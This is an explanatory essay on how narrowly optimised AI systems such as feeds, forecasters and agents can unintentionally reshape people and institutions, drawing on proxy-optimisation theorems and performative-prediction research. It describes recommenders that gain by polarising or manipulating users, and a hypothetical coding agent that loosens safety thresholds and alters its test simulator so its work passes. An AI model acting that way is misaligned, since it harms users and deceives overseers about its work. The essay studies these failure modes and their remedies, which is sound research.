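# Can AI reshape economies and societies without being aimed at doing so?

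## What it means to reshape a system without aiming to

Most commercial AI systems have a narrow job. Engineers pick a number, such as clicks, profit, forecast error or the share of users who like an answer, and train the system to improve it. While doing that job, the system may also change the people and institutions around it. This influence is unintended if neither the system's designers nor its operators sought the change. Economists, political scientists and AI researchers disagree about how far such influence can go, and in particular whether it could change how a whole economy or society works.

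Suppose a company trains its social media feed only to increase the number of comments and shares. The software ranks posts but doesn't write them. Newspapers can see which of their posts spread most widely, and because they want readers, they start to write more posts like those. Over time the news changes, although nobody at the company asked for that.

Newspapers do seem to respond in this way. Shen (2025), in *Platforms as Editors*, a working paper, matched the print and online headlines of the same articles in eleven large US newspapers and scored each headline by how closely its phrases resembled those of Democrats or Republicans in Congress. Online headlines were more slanted than print ones. In July 2022 Facebook announced a change to show users less political content. Before the announcement, the gap between the online and print headlines was about 0.71 points wider for each additional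 point of slant in the print headline; in the three weeks afterwards, it was 0.41 points wider. Views per post fell by roughly a quarter, but people who saw a post engaged with it about as often as before, so the editors were probably reacting to the ranking rather than to a change in readers' tastes. The slant score is crude. In one of Shen's examples, an online headline about a plan to "Repeal the Affordable Care Act" scores as strongly left-leaning, while the print headline about "Dismantling the Care Act" scores as neutral.

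Adaptation of this kind can also be benign and intended by the platform. Facebook changed its ranking in December 2013 and August 2014 to favour quality news, and it meant publishers to respond. Garz and Szucs (2023), in *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook*, found that German newspapers then posted about 30% more substantive political news, with their print editions as the comparison.

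A feed has advisory influence. It affects what people see or hear, but a human still makes the decision, such as which article to read or which headline to run. A system has agentic influence when it acts on its own, as when a hotel's pricing program changes tonight's rates without asking anyone. People can ignore bad advice, but the hotel can only catch a pricing mistake after the program has made it.

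### Where an aim can lie

An aim could belong to the people who designed the feed, to the company that runs it, or to the objective that the software learned. Competition among those who depend on the feed has no aim, but it can favour one outcome as steadily as a planner would. Facebook's 2018 ranking overhaul is a well-documented real case in which these aims and the effects of competition diverged.

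Mark Zuckerberg told Facebook's product teams to help people have "more meaningful social interactions", as Fortune (2018) reported. The company also had a business motive. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found from internal documents that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that staff feared users might eventually leave. Facebook measured success on a points scale, with one point for a like and thirty for a significant comment. Publishers were competing for places in the feed, and BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

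An editor who ran a more divisive post did so on purpose, but the people who designed the feed had wanted its users to get on better. Whether the result was intended therefore depends on whose intention is meant. It counts as unintended influence because the term concerns only what designers and operators intend.

An unintended effect can also be foreseen. Facebook's data scientists warned in internal memos that the change was harming political and news content, and Zuckerberg later declined to apply one proposed remedy widely if it would reduce engagement. By then the company knew about the effect and tolerated it, so it bore some blame even though it had not sought the effect.

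Even within the software, optimization can happen at more than one level. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) gave a learning program two random numbers to predict, each averaging zero, so that the best guess was always zero. They then changed the task so that a guess above 0.5 for one number made the other easier to predict on the next round. An ordinary learner, which adjusts itself after each guess, did not learn to exploit this. Next, they ran many learners side by side and periodically overwrote the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. Learners could then exploit it heavily, although the scoring rule had not changed, because the selection step compared scores over a longer period, in which easier predictions later outweighed the worse guess.

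A company that tries several versions of a feed and keeps whichever one keeps users most engaged is doing something similar by hand. In principle, it could select for changes in its users that no engineer wanted and that no single version of the software had learned to produce. But the experiment is a toy example, and it shows only that this can happen, not how often it does.

### Proxies, side effects and incentives

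Facebook used comments as a proxy for worthwhile conversation. A proxy is a measurable quantity that a company optimises in place of what people care about. Pursuing a proxy can change other things, whether or not those changes raise the proxy itself, and the remedy depends on whether they do.

A side effect is a change that doesn't affect the score a system is optimized for. A navigation app that sends drivers down a quiet street makes the street noisier, but the noise doesn't change journey times, so the app has no incentive to cause or avoid it. An instrumental incentive exists when a change would raise the score. A recommender scored on clicks, for example, would score higher if its users came to like whatever is easiest to supply.

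Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, offer a way to tell side effects from things a system has an incentive to control. In a diagram where arrows run from causes to effects, a system can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows runs from its decision to that thing, and from there to its score. Their example is a lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online and who cares about test results. Attendance is on such a path because the decision affects attendance, which affects the results. Student illness also affects the results, but the decision doesn't affect illness. Reviews of the lecturer's latest research paper neither depend on the decision nor affect the results. The campus café's takings, an example not in the paper, would be a side effect, since the decision may well change them but they don't affect the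 results.

*Agent Incentives* (2021) applies this reasoning to a content recommender. If the system is rewarded for actual clicks, it may gain by shifting users' opinions, because those opinions affect what users click. Engineers could instead reward the clicks that a separately trained model of the user's preferences would predict. Changing the user's opinions would then no longer increase the reward. Those opinions may still change as a side effect, because the redesign removes the system's incentive to change them but still exposes the user to its recommendations.

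An incentive on a diagram also does not establish that a system will act on it. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive that is present, meaning that the behaviour would improve the system's score, one that the system can learn in training, and one that it acts on. A recommender might score better by making its users more predictable but have too little data to learn how.

### Influence, power and control

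Political theorists have long disagreed about whether producing unintended effects counts as power. In *Power* (1938), Bertrand Russell defined power as "the production of intended effects", so that, roughly, a person who achieves more of what they intend has more power. By that definition, a company whose feed accidentally changed every headline in the country would be no more powerful for having done so.

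The political scientist Keith Dowding holds the related view that social power is the ability to change other people's incentives deliberately, and that people who get what they want without acting are lucky. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, reply with ordinary cases. Officials follow a procedure and do not foresee its consequences. Investors move their money, and people they have never heard of lose their jobs as a result. It would be strange to say that the investors had no power over those people merely because they were not thinking of them. Lukes and Haglund do agree with Dowding that it is a mistake, which they call "the paranoid fallacy", to assume that every bad state of affairs is the work of the powerful. Anyone who blames the powerful for a bad outcome has to show that power was present.

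Steven Lukes (2005), in *Power: A Radical View*, does not require power to be exercised intentionally, but he keeps two limits. First, the effects must be foreseeable. A drug company that markets a dangerous drug exercises power over the public even if its managers did not know of the danger, since they could have found out. Cigarette companies exercised no such power before anyone supposed that smoking might be harmful. Second, only agents can have power, whether individuals or bodies such as firms and states. A housing market in which thousands of uncoordinated decisions price out poorer tenants has no power in his sense, though a city government that could fix the problem and does not may well have power.

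The choice between these definitions mostly affects how we assign responsibility. Russell's would settle much of the argument about AI by definition, since no unintended effect could count as power, however large. On Lukes's view, the answer depends partly on whether the company could have known about the effect and could have acted otherwise. Facebook's staff had told their managers about the effect on publishers, so it falls within the company's power from that point at the latest. The ranking software itself would be a means by which the company has power, much as an army is for a state. A system that trades or buys by itself is a harder case, because people disagree about whether to call it an agent. Like Lukes's view, the concept of performative power leaves out intention. It measures how far an operator could shift participants' behaviour by changing its algorithm.

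Influence, the broadest of the three terms, is any effect on what people or institutions do. Power, in Lukes's sense, is an agent's capacity to make a significant and foreseeable difference to others' interests. Control is narrower and means the ability to bring about the result one has chosen and prevent the results one has not. An agent often has some of these without the others. Lukes notes that consequences which frustrate an agent's own intentions may be a sign that the agent lacks power over events. A former Facebook employee told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had grown so complex that the company did not understand how its change might backfire, which suggests that it had a lot of influence but not much control.

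### Accident, misuse and structure

Writers on AI risk have often sorted harms into misuse, where someone uses a system unethically, and accident, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) object that both categories focus on the last step before the harm. They add a structural perspective, which covers how a technology changes the circumstances in which people make decisions. Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. On one much-debated reading, interlocking timetables pushed states into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation even though the railways were working as intended.

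The practical test is whether the risk would fall much if one agent behaved differently. When it would not, Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare the situation to an avalanche, where it is more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

The feed does not fit neatly under misuse, accident or structure. Nobody misused it, and "accident" is a poor fit because the software raised the number it was meant to raise. Structure describes the publishers' position well enough, since a single newspaper that held out would have lost readers and left the news much as it was. It describes the company's position less well, because the headlines in Shen's data changed within weeks of an announcement by that one firm, so a single agent could make a difference. Structure does help to explain why the firm was reluctant. Zwetsloot and Dafoe make the same point with Uber's fatal self-driving crash of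 2018. The car had detected the victim early enough to stop, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the vehicle look worse than its competitors.

The choice of label also affects who is blamed. In a comment on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. That is a reason to run the counterfactual test before calling something structural.

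### How much change counts as reshaping

Almost any product changes somebody's behaviour a little, so a claim that AI is powerful enough to reshape a society needs a measure of how much it changes. That measure will always be partly a value judgement, as Lukes says of all comparisons of power, because people must decide which outcomes matter. The rest depends on four things that researchers can at least try to observe: the reach, size, persistence and correctability of the change. A system can score high on one and low on another. For example, a slight nudge to a hundred million voters may matter more than a complete change of mind in a few thousand.

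Reach is the number of people affected. About 30% of US adults regularly got news on Facebook in 2023, according to a Pew survey that Shen cites. A changed headline also reaches people outside that group, because newspapers tend to run much the same wording on their own websites.

Size is how large the change is for those it affects, and it depends heavily on what is being measured. Shen estimates, from a model of readers, platform and publishers, that removing the ranking's own weight on ideology would eliminate roughly 90% of the additional slant in online headlines. That is 90% of the difference between two versions of a headline, and it does not measure how partisan the readers are.

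A change is persistent if it outlasts the exposure. The change in headlines looks fairly reversible, since they changed quickly when the incentive did, although Shen's longest window covers only four weeks on either side of the announcement. Newsrooms may be slower to change back, because jobs devoted to social media or search do not disappear when a ranking formula changes. The New York Times appointed its first social media editor in 2009 and was advertising for a search-optimisation editor in 2023.

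Correctability is whether people can notice an effect, stop it and undo it, and how much effort or loss that involves. Facebook noticed early, when its own surveys in the summer of 2018 found many users saying that their feeds had got worse. By the spring of 2020 the company had removed one of the suspect ranking signals for civic and health content. It did not begin to rely less on comments and shares for ranking political posts more broadly until 2021, Hagey and Horwitz report. Its engineers had a testable fix well before then, but the company held back because it expected to lose engagement.

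## The case that optimising a narrow target is enough

One argument that AI could reshape a society by accident is that it may disrupt whatever its target leaves out. If a heating program's only task is to cut a building's fuel bill, it will turn the heating off, because its score does not depend on whether anyone is cold. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that when a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those others, the result may be highly undesirable. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

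Russell was contributing to a discussion of Jaron Lanier's essay *The Myth Of AI* (2014), which likened the fear of a machine takeover to a religious belief. Russell's point does not depend on a takeover. The heating program is not hostile to the tenants, and it could be very simple.

### What people can measure

In *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) extended the idea from one program to a whole society. The first part of his essay is about trial and error, and systems that seek influence for themselves appear only in the second part.

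A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, since it soon finds out whether they changed Bob's mind. This kind of trial and error can't help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because nobody can run that experiment a thousand times and compare the results, so whoever helps him has to understand why their advice is good.

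Christiano gives other examples. It is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to raise people's reported life satisfaction than to help them live well. Someone can feel less uncertain without knowing any more, or grow richer on paper without gaining control over more resources. Institutions already tend to pursue the goals that are easier to measure. Christiano expects machine learning to make those goals even easier to pursue relative to the others, because it lets institutions try a huge number of strategies and keep the ones that raise the number.

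At first, a measurable target is a decent proxy for the real aim, since a company can raise its profit by making a better product. Eventually, Christiano thinks, raising profit will mostly mean manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. He expects police forces that aim to reduce complaints to suppress them and hide their own failures. Legislators will get better at seeming to solve problems, and the public will find those problems harder to notice. Investors will try to use their growing profits to affect the world, but advisers will manipulate them into believing that they have succeeded.

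People will notice some of these problems, and for a while they will be able to fix them by improving the measures and banning particular abuses. But as the system grows more complex, the problems become too hard for people to fix by reasoning. They then have to find fixes by trial and error too, which requires another measurable goal.

Christiano's essay is a forecast and offers no data. The early stages he describes would be hard to distinguish from ordinary life, since he expects people to actually get richer for a while and compares the trend to corporate lobbying. He also doubts that there will be a moment when everyone agrees things have gone wrong, so neither the absence of such a moment nor the lobbying we see today can be used to test his forecast. The forecast applies only if we fail to solve "intent alignment", roughly the problem of building AI that tries to do what its operators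 want.

### Why the omitted features fall

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned the intuition into a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each thing a person cares about. More of each is better, and each has a lower bound. Raising any number uses up limited resources, so they cannot all be high. The person's true utility depends on all L numbers. The person cannot write all of that down, so they give a robot a proxy utility that depends on only some of the numbers. The robot then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

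Their example is a content feed whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and screen space. The designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy because they are easier to measure. In a simulation that starts with high diversity and well-being, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting point. If none of the four can go below zero, the best possible total is 20, with 5 of each. The proxy is highest with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement quality and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.

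To see why nothing is left of the other two, suppose the robot has finished and the feed still has some diversity. Removing a little of it would free some attention without changing the proxy, which doesn't include diversity. The robot could then use that attention to earn more revenue, which would raise the proxy, so it had not finished. The same reasoning applies to every omitted feature above its lower bound. If the process settles, all of them end up at their minimum.

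Lowering diversity frees resources that raise the score, so the robot has an instrumental incentive to lower it. That incentive exists only because diversity and revenue compete for the same attention. When a navigation app sends drivers down a quiet street, the noise doesn't compete with journey times for anything, so the argument gives no reason to expect the noise to reach an extreme. Some things the proxy leaves out even help to raise it. For example, a company that cares only about output still needs employees who are well enough to work. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model excludes such cases because every feature in it uses up resources and none adds to them.

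### A worked example

The philosopher Sven Neth illustrates the theorem in *Against Proxy Optimization* with two features, which could be happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y. Neither feature can fall below zero, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so each extra unit of a feature uses twice as many resources as the one before. True utility is highest, at about 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32. But beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone.

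Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), where true utility is 6. Some resources are still unused, and a system that uses those first can raise happiness without reducing beauty. After that, it has to give up beauty to raise happiness, and each further gain requires a larger loss of beauty.

| Stage | Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Unused resources spent | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
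| One unit of beauty gone | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Two units gone | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| All beauty gone | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The last unit of beauty adds less than a tenth of a unit of happiness, but the system still makes the trade because it raises the proxy.

If the world starts at (2, 2) instead, true utility is 4. The system ends in the same corner, where utility is about 4.25, so the world is slightly better off than before. But a system that spent the unused resources first would have passed through (4, 2), where utility was 6. Someone who compared only the start and the end would see a small gain and miss the drop from 6 to about 4.25.

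### When the result is worse than doing nothing

Features that end at their minimum are not necessarily a disaster, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell needed a further condition, compactness, to show that the person loses out. For every level of utility, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and reach at least that level, ignoring the lower bounds, must be closed and bounded. Loosely, a world that keeps moving in any one direction eventually either violates the resource constraint or falls below the chosen level of utility. They prove that this condition holds exactly when optimising any incomplete proxy will push true utility down to any level, however low, provided that some omitted feature has a low enough lower bound.

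Neth thinks that compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because of the proviso about lower bounds. His own example satisfies compactness, but the world that starts at (2, 2) ends up better off because beauty cannot fall below zero. The theorem shows that a proxy would do unlimited damage if things could get bad enough, but not whether they can.

Compactness is too strong a condition because it rules out any utility function with a lower bound. Suppose we put x + y through an S-shaped curve that keeps utility between 0 and 1. This changes neither the best state nor the corner that the proxy leads to. But every state now has a utility of at least 0, however far its features fall, so the set of states that meet this threshold is unbounded and compactness fails. A condition meant to explain proxy failure should not depend on such a change of scale.

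Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires at least one omitted feature to be above its minimum whenever true utility is at its highest feasible value. A system that maximises the proxy then can't reach the best state, although it may still improve on the present one, as it does from (2, 2). *Actual Balance* is stronger. It requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. Full optimisation must then leave people worse off than if they had done nothing. The starting point (2, 2) does not satisfy Actual Balance, but (3, 3) does, since no state without beauty has a utility above 4.25.

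The argument depends heavily on Actual Balance. The theorem establishes that the omitted feature will reach its minimum, and Actual Balance adds that this would be worse than the status quo, so the conclusion follows directly from the two. Neth defends Actual Balance by arguing that the world is already at least somewhat well rounded. He imagines an academic department that maximises its number of publications. Publishing many more papers might make up for each being slightly less significant, but no number of papers would make up for having no significance at all. This is convincing for research, but whether Actual Balance holds for other features depends on how low they can go.

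### Writing a better target

An obvious response is to put the missing features into the target. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to specify. They consider very capable systems with a fixed objective that scores outcomes rather than actions, and use two robots as baselines. The first knows nothing about the world or its designer's wishes, and would probably just fall over. The second is superintelligent and maximises an arbitrary objective, so it might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. The ignorant robot does far better because it isn't competent enough to do much harm. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set somewhere between the results of these two robots.

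Under their assumptions, a capable system can stay above the threshold only if its objective contains at least (1/p) × D bits about what the designer really wants. Here p is the highest average chance, across possible environments, that the system could bring about any one outcome if it tried. D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it compares two coins, one that lands heads with probability equal to the safety threshold and one that does so with probability roughly equal to the value an arbitrary objective achieves. D grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. The factor 1/p is roughly the number of safe outcomes the designer has to list, in case the first ones prove impossible. For a company's coding agent, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the list might need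 millions or billions of outcomes.

The bound relies on the drastic assumption that knowing how good one outcome is tells the system nothing about any other. Someone who knows that a power company doesn't want a blackout on Monday can guess that it doesn't want one on Tuesday either. Marklund and colleagues also consider a system that generalises perfectly within clusters of similar outcomes but not at all between them, and argue that the requirement would still be prohibitive. A system that could also generalise between clusters might need much less.

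A target that looks reasonable could still fail. In one hypothetical example, a power company scores a coding agent on how few outages occur and on whether its code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. So the agent loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Both scores look good, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. The company could forbid this trick once it knew about it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

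The paper also contains a more encouraging result, called Goldilocks' Law. If a system optimises weakly enough and stays close to a harmless default, then some proxy, however little information it contains, does better than the default. Neth's example has the same pattern, since the first step from (3, 3) was an improvement.

### Stopping when things get worse

Neth suggests a way to keep the early gains and avoid the later losses. People build the best proxy they can and let the system optimise it. If true utility starts to fall, they stop, look for a better proxy and begin again. A system that started at (3, 3) and stopped at (3.58, 3) would reach a utility of 6.58, close to the best possible. The method doesn't guarantee a result that good, and it may achieve nothing if true utility falls from the start.

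Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have a more ambitious version. The person replaces the proxy at regular intervals so that it covers the features that currently matter most and least relative to the resources they use, while the robot holds everything else constant. Given some further assumptions, this converges on the best feasible state. Neth objects that anyone who could measure all of this would hardly need a proxy. In his own version, people need to know only whether things are getting better or worse.

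It can still be hard to know whether a system is doing harm. Some harms take years to appear, and by then it may be too late to stop them. Even when people can see that life is getting worse, the cause may be something else, such as a natural disaster, and the system may be helping. People also have to be able to switch the system off. Christiano's forecast is a particular problem for this remedy, because he expects optimisation to damage people's ability to notice problems.

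Neth mentions that an organisation might have legal or institutional reasons to carry on after its proxy has failed, but he sets the matter aside. At Facebook, the main obstacle was the company's fear of losing engagement.

### From the model to a society

The theorem covers where an optimiser ends up, but not how long it takes to get there. If a proxy would take two centuries to do its damage, people will probably replace it first. Facebook's formula for ranking political posts, for example, lasted about three years. But replacing a proxy may not solve the problem, because the new one will leave out something else.

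The model also has only one optimiser, and the person can change the world only through it. In a real society, many people and firms pursue different goals. Readers can close an app they dislike, and a court or a competitor can protect something the app is gradually damaging. Neth accepts that the optimiser's lack of full control might prevent the worst outcomes, but he thinks it would be unwise to assume that outside forces will always improve matters. Shen's newspapers, for example, were outside Facebook's control but spread the effects of its ranking.

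Outside institutions can also raise the lower bounds. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point out that contracts between people are usually incomplete too and rely on support from outside the contract. A builder's contract may not mention the neighbours' fence, but the builder knows that laws and customs protect it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI that can fill gaps in its instructions as people do. A legal minimum can help even if the AI cannot do this. If the law in Neth's example required at least 2 units of beauty, the system that started at (3, 3) would stop at (4, 2). Utility would be 6, the same as at the start, instead of 4.25.

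The economist Robin Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, objects that Christiano's fear doesn't fit what economists have found about agents, meaning people who are paid to act for someone else. When employers cannot see everything an agent knows and does, the agent may be able to earn extra, and the employers get less of what they want. That loss is much less serious than society losing control of its future. However, economists' models rarely include agents who are more capable than their employers, so they are weak evidence about AI that is more capable than the people it works for.

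Today's social media feeds come fairly close to the model's conditions, but only on the user's own screen. The ranking software controls every slot, and a post can only move up if another moves down. The software has no such control over newspapers, voters or advertisers, and the model also leaves out how recommendations change what users want. But feeds do operate at scale, and Neth notes that a failing proxy matters much more when a system applies it across the whole planet than when one person follows it.

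Chatbots fit the model better in training than in use. Companies train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and Neth regards their tendency to flatter users as a case of proxy failure. But Marklund and colleagues note that developers often limit this optimisation by keeping the chatbot close to an earlier version or by stopping training early. Developers then usually deploy the chatbot with its parameters frozen, so it is no longer explicitly optimising an outcome, although some researchers worry that it might behave as if it were. Optimisation could also resume if a company repeatedly released new versions and kept the ones that did best on some measure of use.

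An AI agent with a profit target, a budget and the authority to spend it would be closer to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot, because it could move resources itself. The power company's coding agent is a hypothetical example of such a system. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most of the known cases of systems exploiting a flaw in their objective were benign.

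## How prediction and recommendation change the people they serve

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model treats people's preferences as fixed while a system changes the world around them. But forecasts and recommendations also affect the people whose behaviour determines the system's score. Sometimes the system has an incentive to change these people because doing so would raise its score. It can also change them without that incentive, because it keeps learning from people it has already influenced.

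Suppose a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default, and therefore charges her a high interest rate. The higher payments make a default more likely, so the estimate helps bring about what it predicted. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call predictions "performative" when they influence the outcome they predict. Such a prediction can also make the predicted outcome less likely. For example, if police send more officers to a district because of a crime forecast, the officers may deter the crime.

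Standard machine learning assumes that the model does not affect the source of its data. Perdomo and colleagues let the source depend on the model, so that each choice of the model's parameters, θ, produces its own distribution of outcomes, D(θ). When companies find that their data have changed, they usually retrain the model on newer data. If the model caused the change, the retrained model will change the data again, and the cycle may or may not settle down.

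### A forecast that doubles what it measures

A hypothetical news site forecasts public interest in a topic and gives the topic more space when the forecast is higher. Without a forecast, interest would be 10. The coverage raises interest by half the forecast, so interest is 10 + 0.5 × the forecast. The site's first forecast is 10, based on data from before it started forecasting. After each round, its engineers retrain the model on the latest level of interest.

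| Round | Forecast | Interest that follows | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 2 | 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 19.38 | 0.63 |
| Limit | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Each retraining only fits the forecast to the latest data. The error halves every time, so the engineers would think their model is improving, and in a sense it is. Meanwhile, interest in the topic approaches twice its original level.

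A forecast of 20 is a stable point, meaning the model best fits the data that its own use produces, so retraining would return the same model. Anyone who looked only at the site's recent records would find an accurate forecast and no sign that it had changed anything. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that predictors can actively shape the data and still make forecasts that are "computationally indistinguishable" from the true outcomes. A record of accuracy is therefore no evidence that a forecaster has left people unchanged.

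### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, meaning that the distribution of outcomes moves by at most ε units when the parameters change by one unit. γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss, the penalty for error, curves as the parameters change. β is an upper limit on how fast the slope of the loss changes when either the parameters or the data change. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the threshold is 1. The news site's readers have a sensitivity of 0.5, so retraining converges.

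The stable point in this example is 10/(1 − ε), so it rises steeply as people follow forecasts more closely. If their interest rose above the baseline by 90% of the forecast, it would settle at 100, ten times the baseline. If it rose by the full forecast, it would grow by 10 every round and never settle. A real audience has limited attention, so its response would eventually level off.

People might instead avoid whatever the site forecasts, as drivers avoid a road they expect to be busy. If interest falls below 10 by half the forecast, successive forecasts are 10, 5, 7.5 and 6.25, eventually settling at about 6.7. If it falls by the full forecast, the forecasts alternate between 10 and 0 forever, and each retrained model is wrong as soon as the site uses it.

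Later researchers have worked on making retraining settle in more cases. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of this work, describes one method that slows retraining to prevent large jumps between versions. This helps the forecaster, who wants a model that stays accurate, but it doesn't show whether the public is better off with an interest of 20 than of 10.

### The most accurate forecaster may change people more

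A stable forecast fits the data it produces, but another forecast might produce data that are easier to fit. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic applies to two equally large groups of readers. Without a forecast, 70% of the keen readers and 30% of the reluctant ones would click on a political story. The site's forecast moves each group's click rate by a quarter of the distance between the forecast and 50%.

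Retraining settles on a forecast of about 77% for the keen readers, and about 77% of them click. But the site could reduce its average squared error from 0.179 to 0.170 by forecasting 90%. Only 80% would then click, so the forecast would be ten points too high, but the error would still be lower because clicks are easier to predict when the click rate is closer to 0% or 100%. For the same reason, the site would forecast 10% for the reluctant readers, and their click rate would fall to 20%.

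The two groups start 40 points apart. Ordinary retraining widens the gap to about 53 points, and a system that fully minimised its error would widen it to 60. Nobody gave either system the goal of polarising the readers, but only the error-minimising one gains by doing so.

Perdomo and colleagues show that stable forecasts are close to error-minimising ones when people respond weakly to forecasts and the loss function curves sharply enough. Otherwise, the two can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges on the forecast with the largest error.

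### Predict-O-Matic

In Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a start-up is building a machine to answer everyone's questions about the future. An intern points out that the machine's forecasts will influence events, because if it predicts that stocks will rise, they will. The founder replies that the machine will be impartial and that people can react as they like. But several forecasts might each come true if announced, so something has to determine which one the machine gives. The founder suggests choosing at random. The intern objects that whole nations may depend on the choice, and wants the machine to pick the forecast that leads to the best future, which would require giving it human values.

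The news site has only one stable point because its readers meet Perdomo and colleagues' condition. A bank run could have two stable points. If depositors trust the machine, a forecast that their bank will fail makes them withdraw their money, while a forecast that it will survive reassures them. Either forecast would be accurate, so rewarding accuracy doesn't favor one over the other. Whether the bank fails might depend on which forecast the machine happened to start with.

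John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, suggests that the machine might have no special concept of itself. Its model of the world could include an accurate forecaster called Predict-O-Matic, just as it includes banks and voters, without identifying that forecaster as the machine. It would then have no reason to choose forecasts for their effects. This is a fair answer to the fear that the machine would deliberately steer events, but a model can change events without a concept of itself, as the news site's model does when interest in its topic doubles.

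### Telling an incentive from a side effect

The diagrams introduced earlier help separate these cases. The test in *Agent Incentives* is whether the score would differ if a system could choose its effect on one variable separately from its other effects. The paper also proves that the path rule works in both directions, so an incentive is possible if and only if a path runs from the decision through the variable to the score.

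Whether the news site's model has an incentive to change readers depends on how engineers score its forecasts. When they retrain the model, they compare possible forecasts with interest figures they have already recorded. The diagram has no arrow from the new forecast to the old figures, so training creates no incentive to change readers, and the rise in interest is a side effect. If the engineers instead scored each forecast against the interest that followed it, the diagram would have an arrow from the forecast to interest and another from interest to the error. The model could then have an incentive to make readers easier to predict.

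*Agent Incentives* proposes a remedy: reward a recommender for predicted clicks rather than real ones. This works only if the predictions describe what users would have clicked before the recommender influenced them. If the predictor were trained on people who had already read a long series of recommended posts, its predictions would reflect the feed's influence. The paper suggests predicting how many clicks each post would get if users saw it on its own.

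A diagram of this kind can't show how strong an incentive is. Drawing one also requires knowing which variables affect which. That is often easy for the parts engineers built, such as the link from clicks to reward, but much harder for the effect of a month of posts on a reader's opinions.

### Incentives that training can reveal

The training process can matter as much as the score. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden when a learner behaves as if the incentive were absent. In their number-guessing experiment, adding an outer training loop that repeatedly copied the best learners revealed a hidden incentive.

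Krueger and colleagues found the same pattern in a game based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the program half a point in the current round and gains it a full point in the next. They trained the program to maximize only its score in the current round, so it should always defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did. With the outer loop, many programs learned to cooperate. Larger populations and more frequent copying both made this more common. A recommender would be doing the same thing if it gave up some clicks today to make a user more predictable tomorrow.

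Such an incentive can also show up without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues set Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, to value only the current round. In three of five runs, it still failed the test, cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. The program tended to repeat its last move, so it usually cooperated just after it had cooperated in the previous round, when rewards were higher. The method gave the current move some of the credit for those rewards.

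Krueger and colleagues reduced this behaviour with context swapping. They trained many learners, each in its own instance of the environment, and moved every learner to a different one after each step, so a learner that gave up points to improve its environment left the benefit to the next learner. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen in ordinary training, with some exceptions. With ten learners and copying after every step, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

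The remedy didn't work well in Krueger and colleagues' simulation of a news recommender. Showing simulated users an article made them more interested in similar ones, and users who liked what they saw used the service more. The outer loop made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Once accuracy exceeded about 60%, the outer loop changed users more than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. After a few hundred steps, the users were typically all of one type. The researchers programmed how users react to articles, so the experiment is evidence about training methods, not about how readily real people change.

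### Making preferences easier to satisfy

A recommender that looks further ahead can have this incentive without an outer loop. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a simulation in which a recommender learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, so that later ones catering to the polarised views would succeed more consistently.

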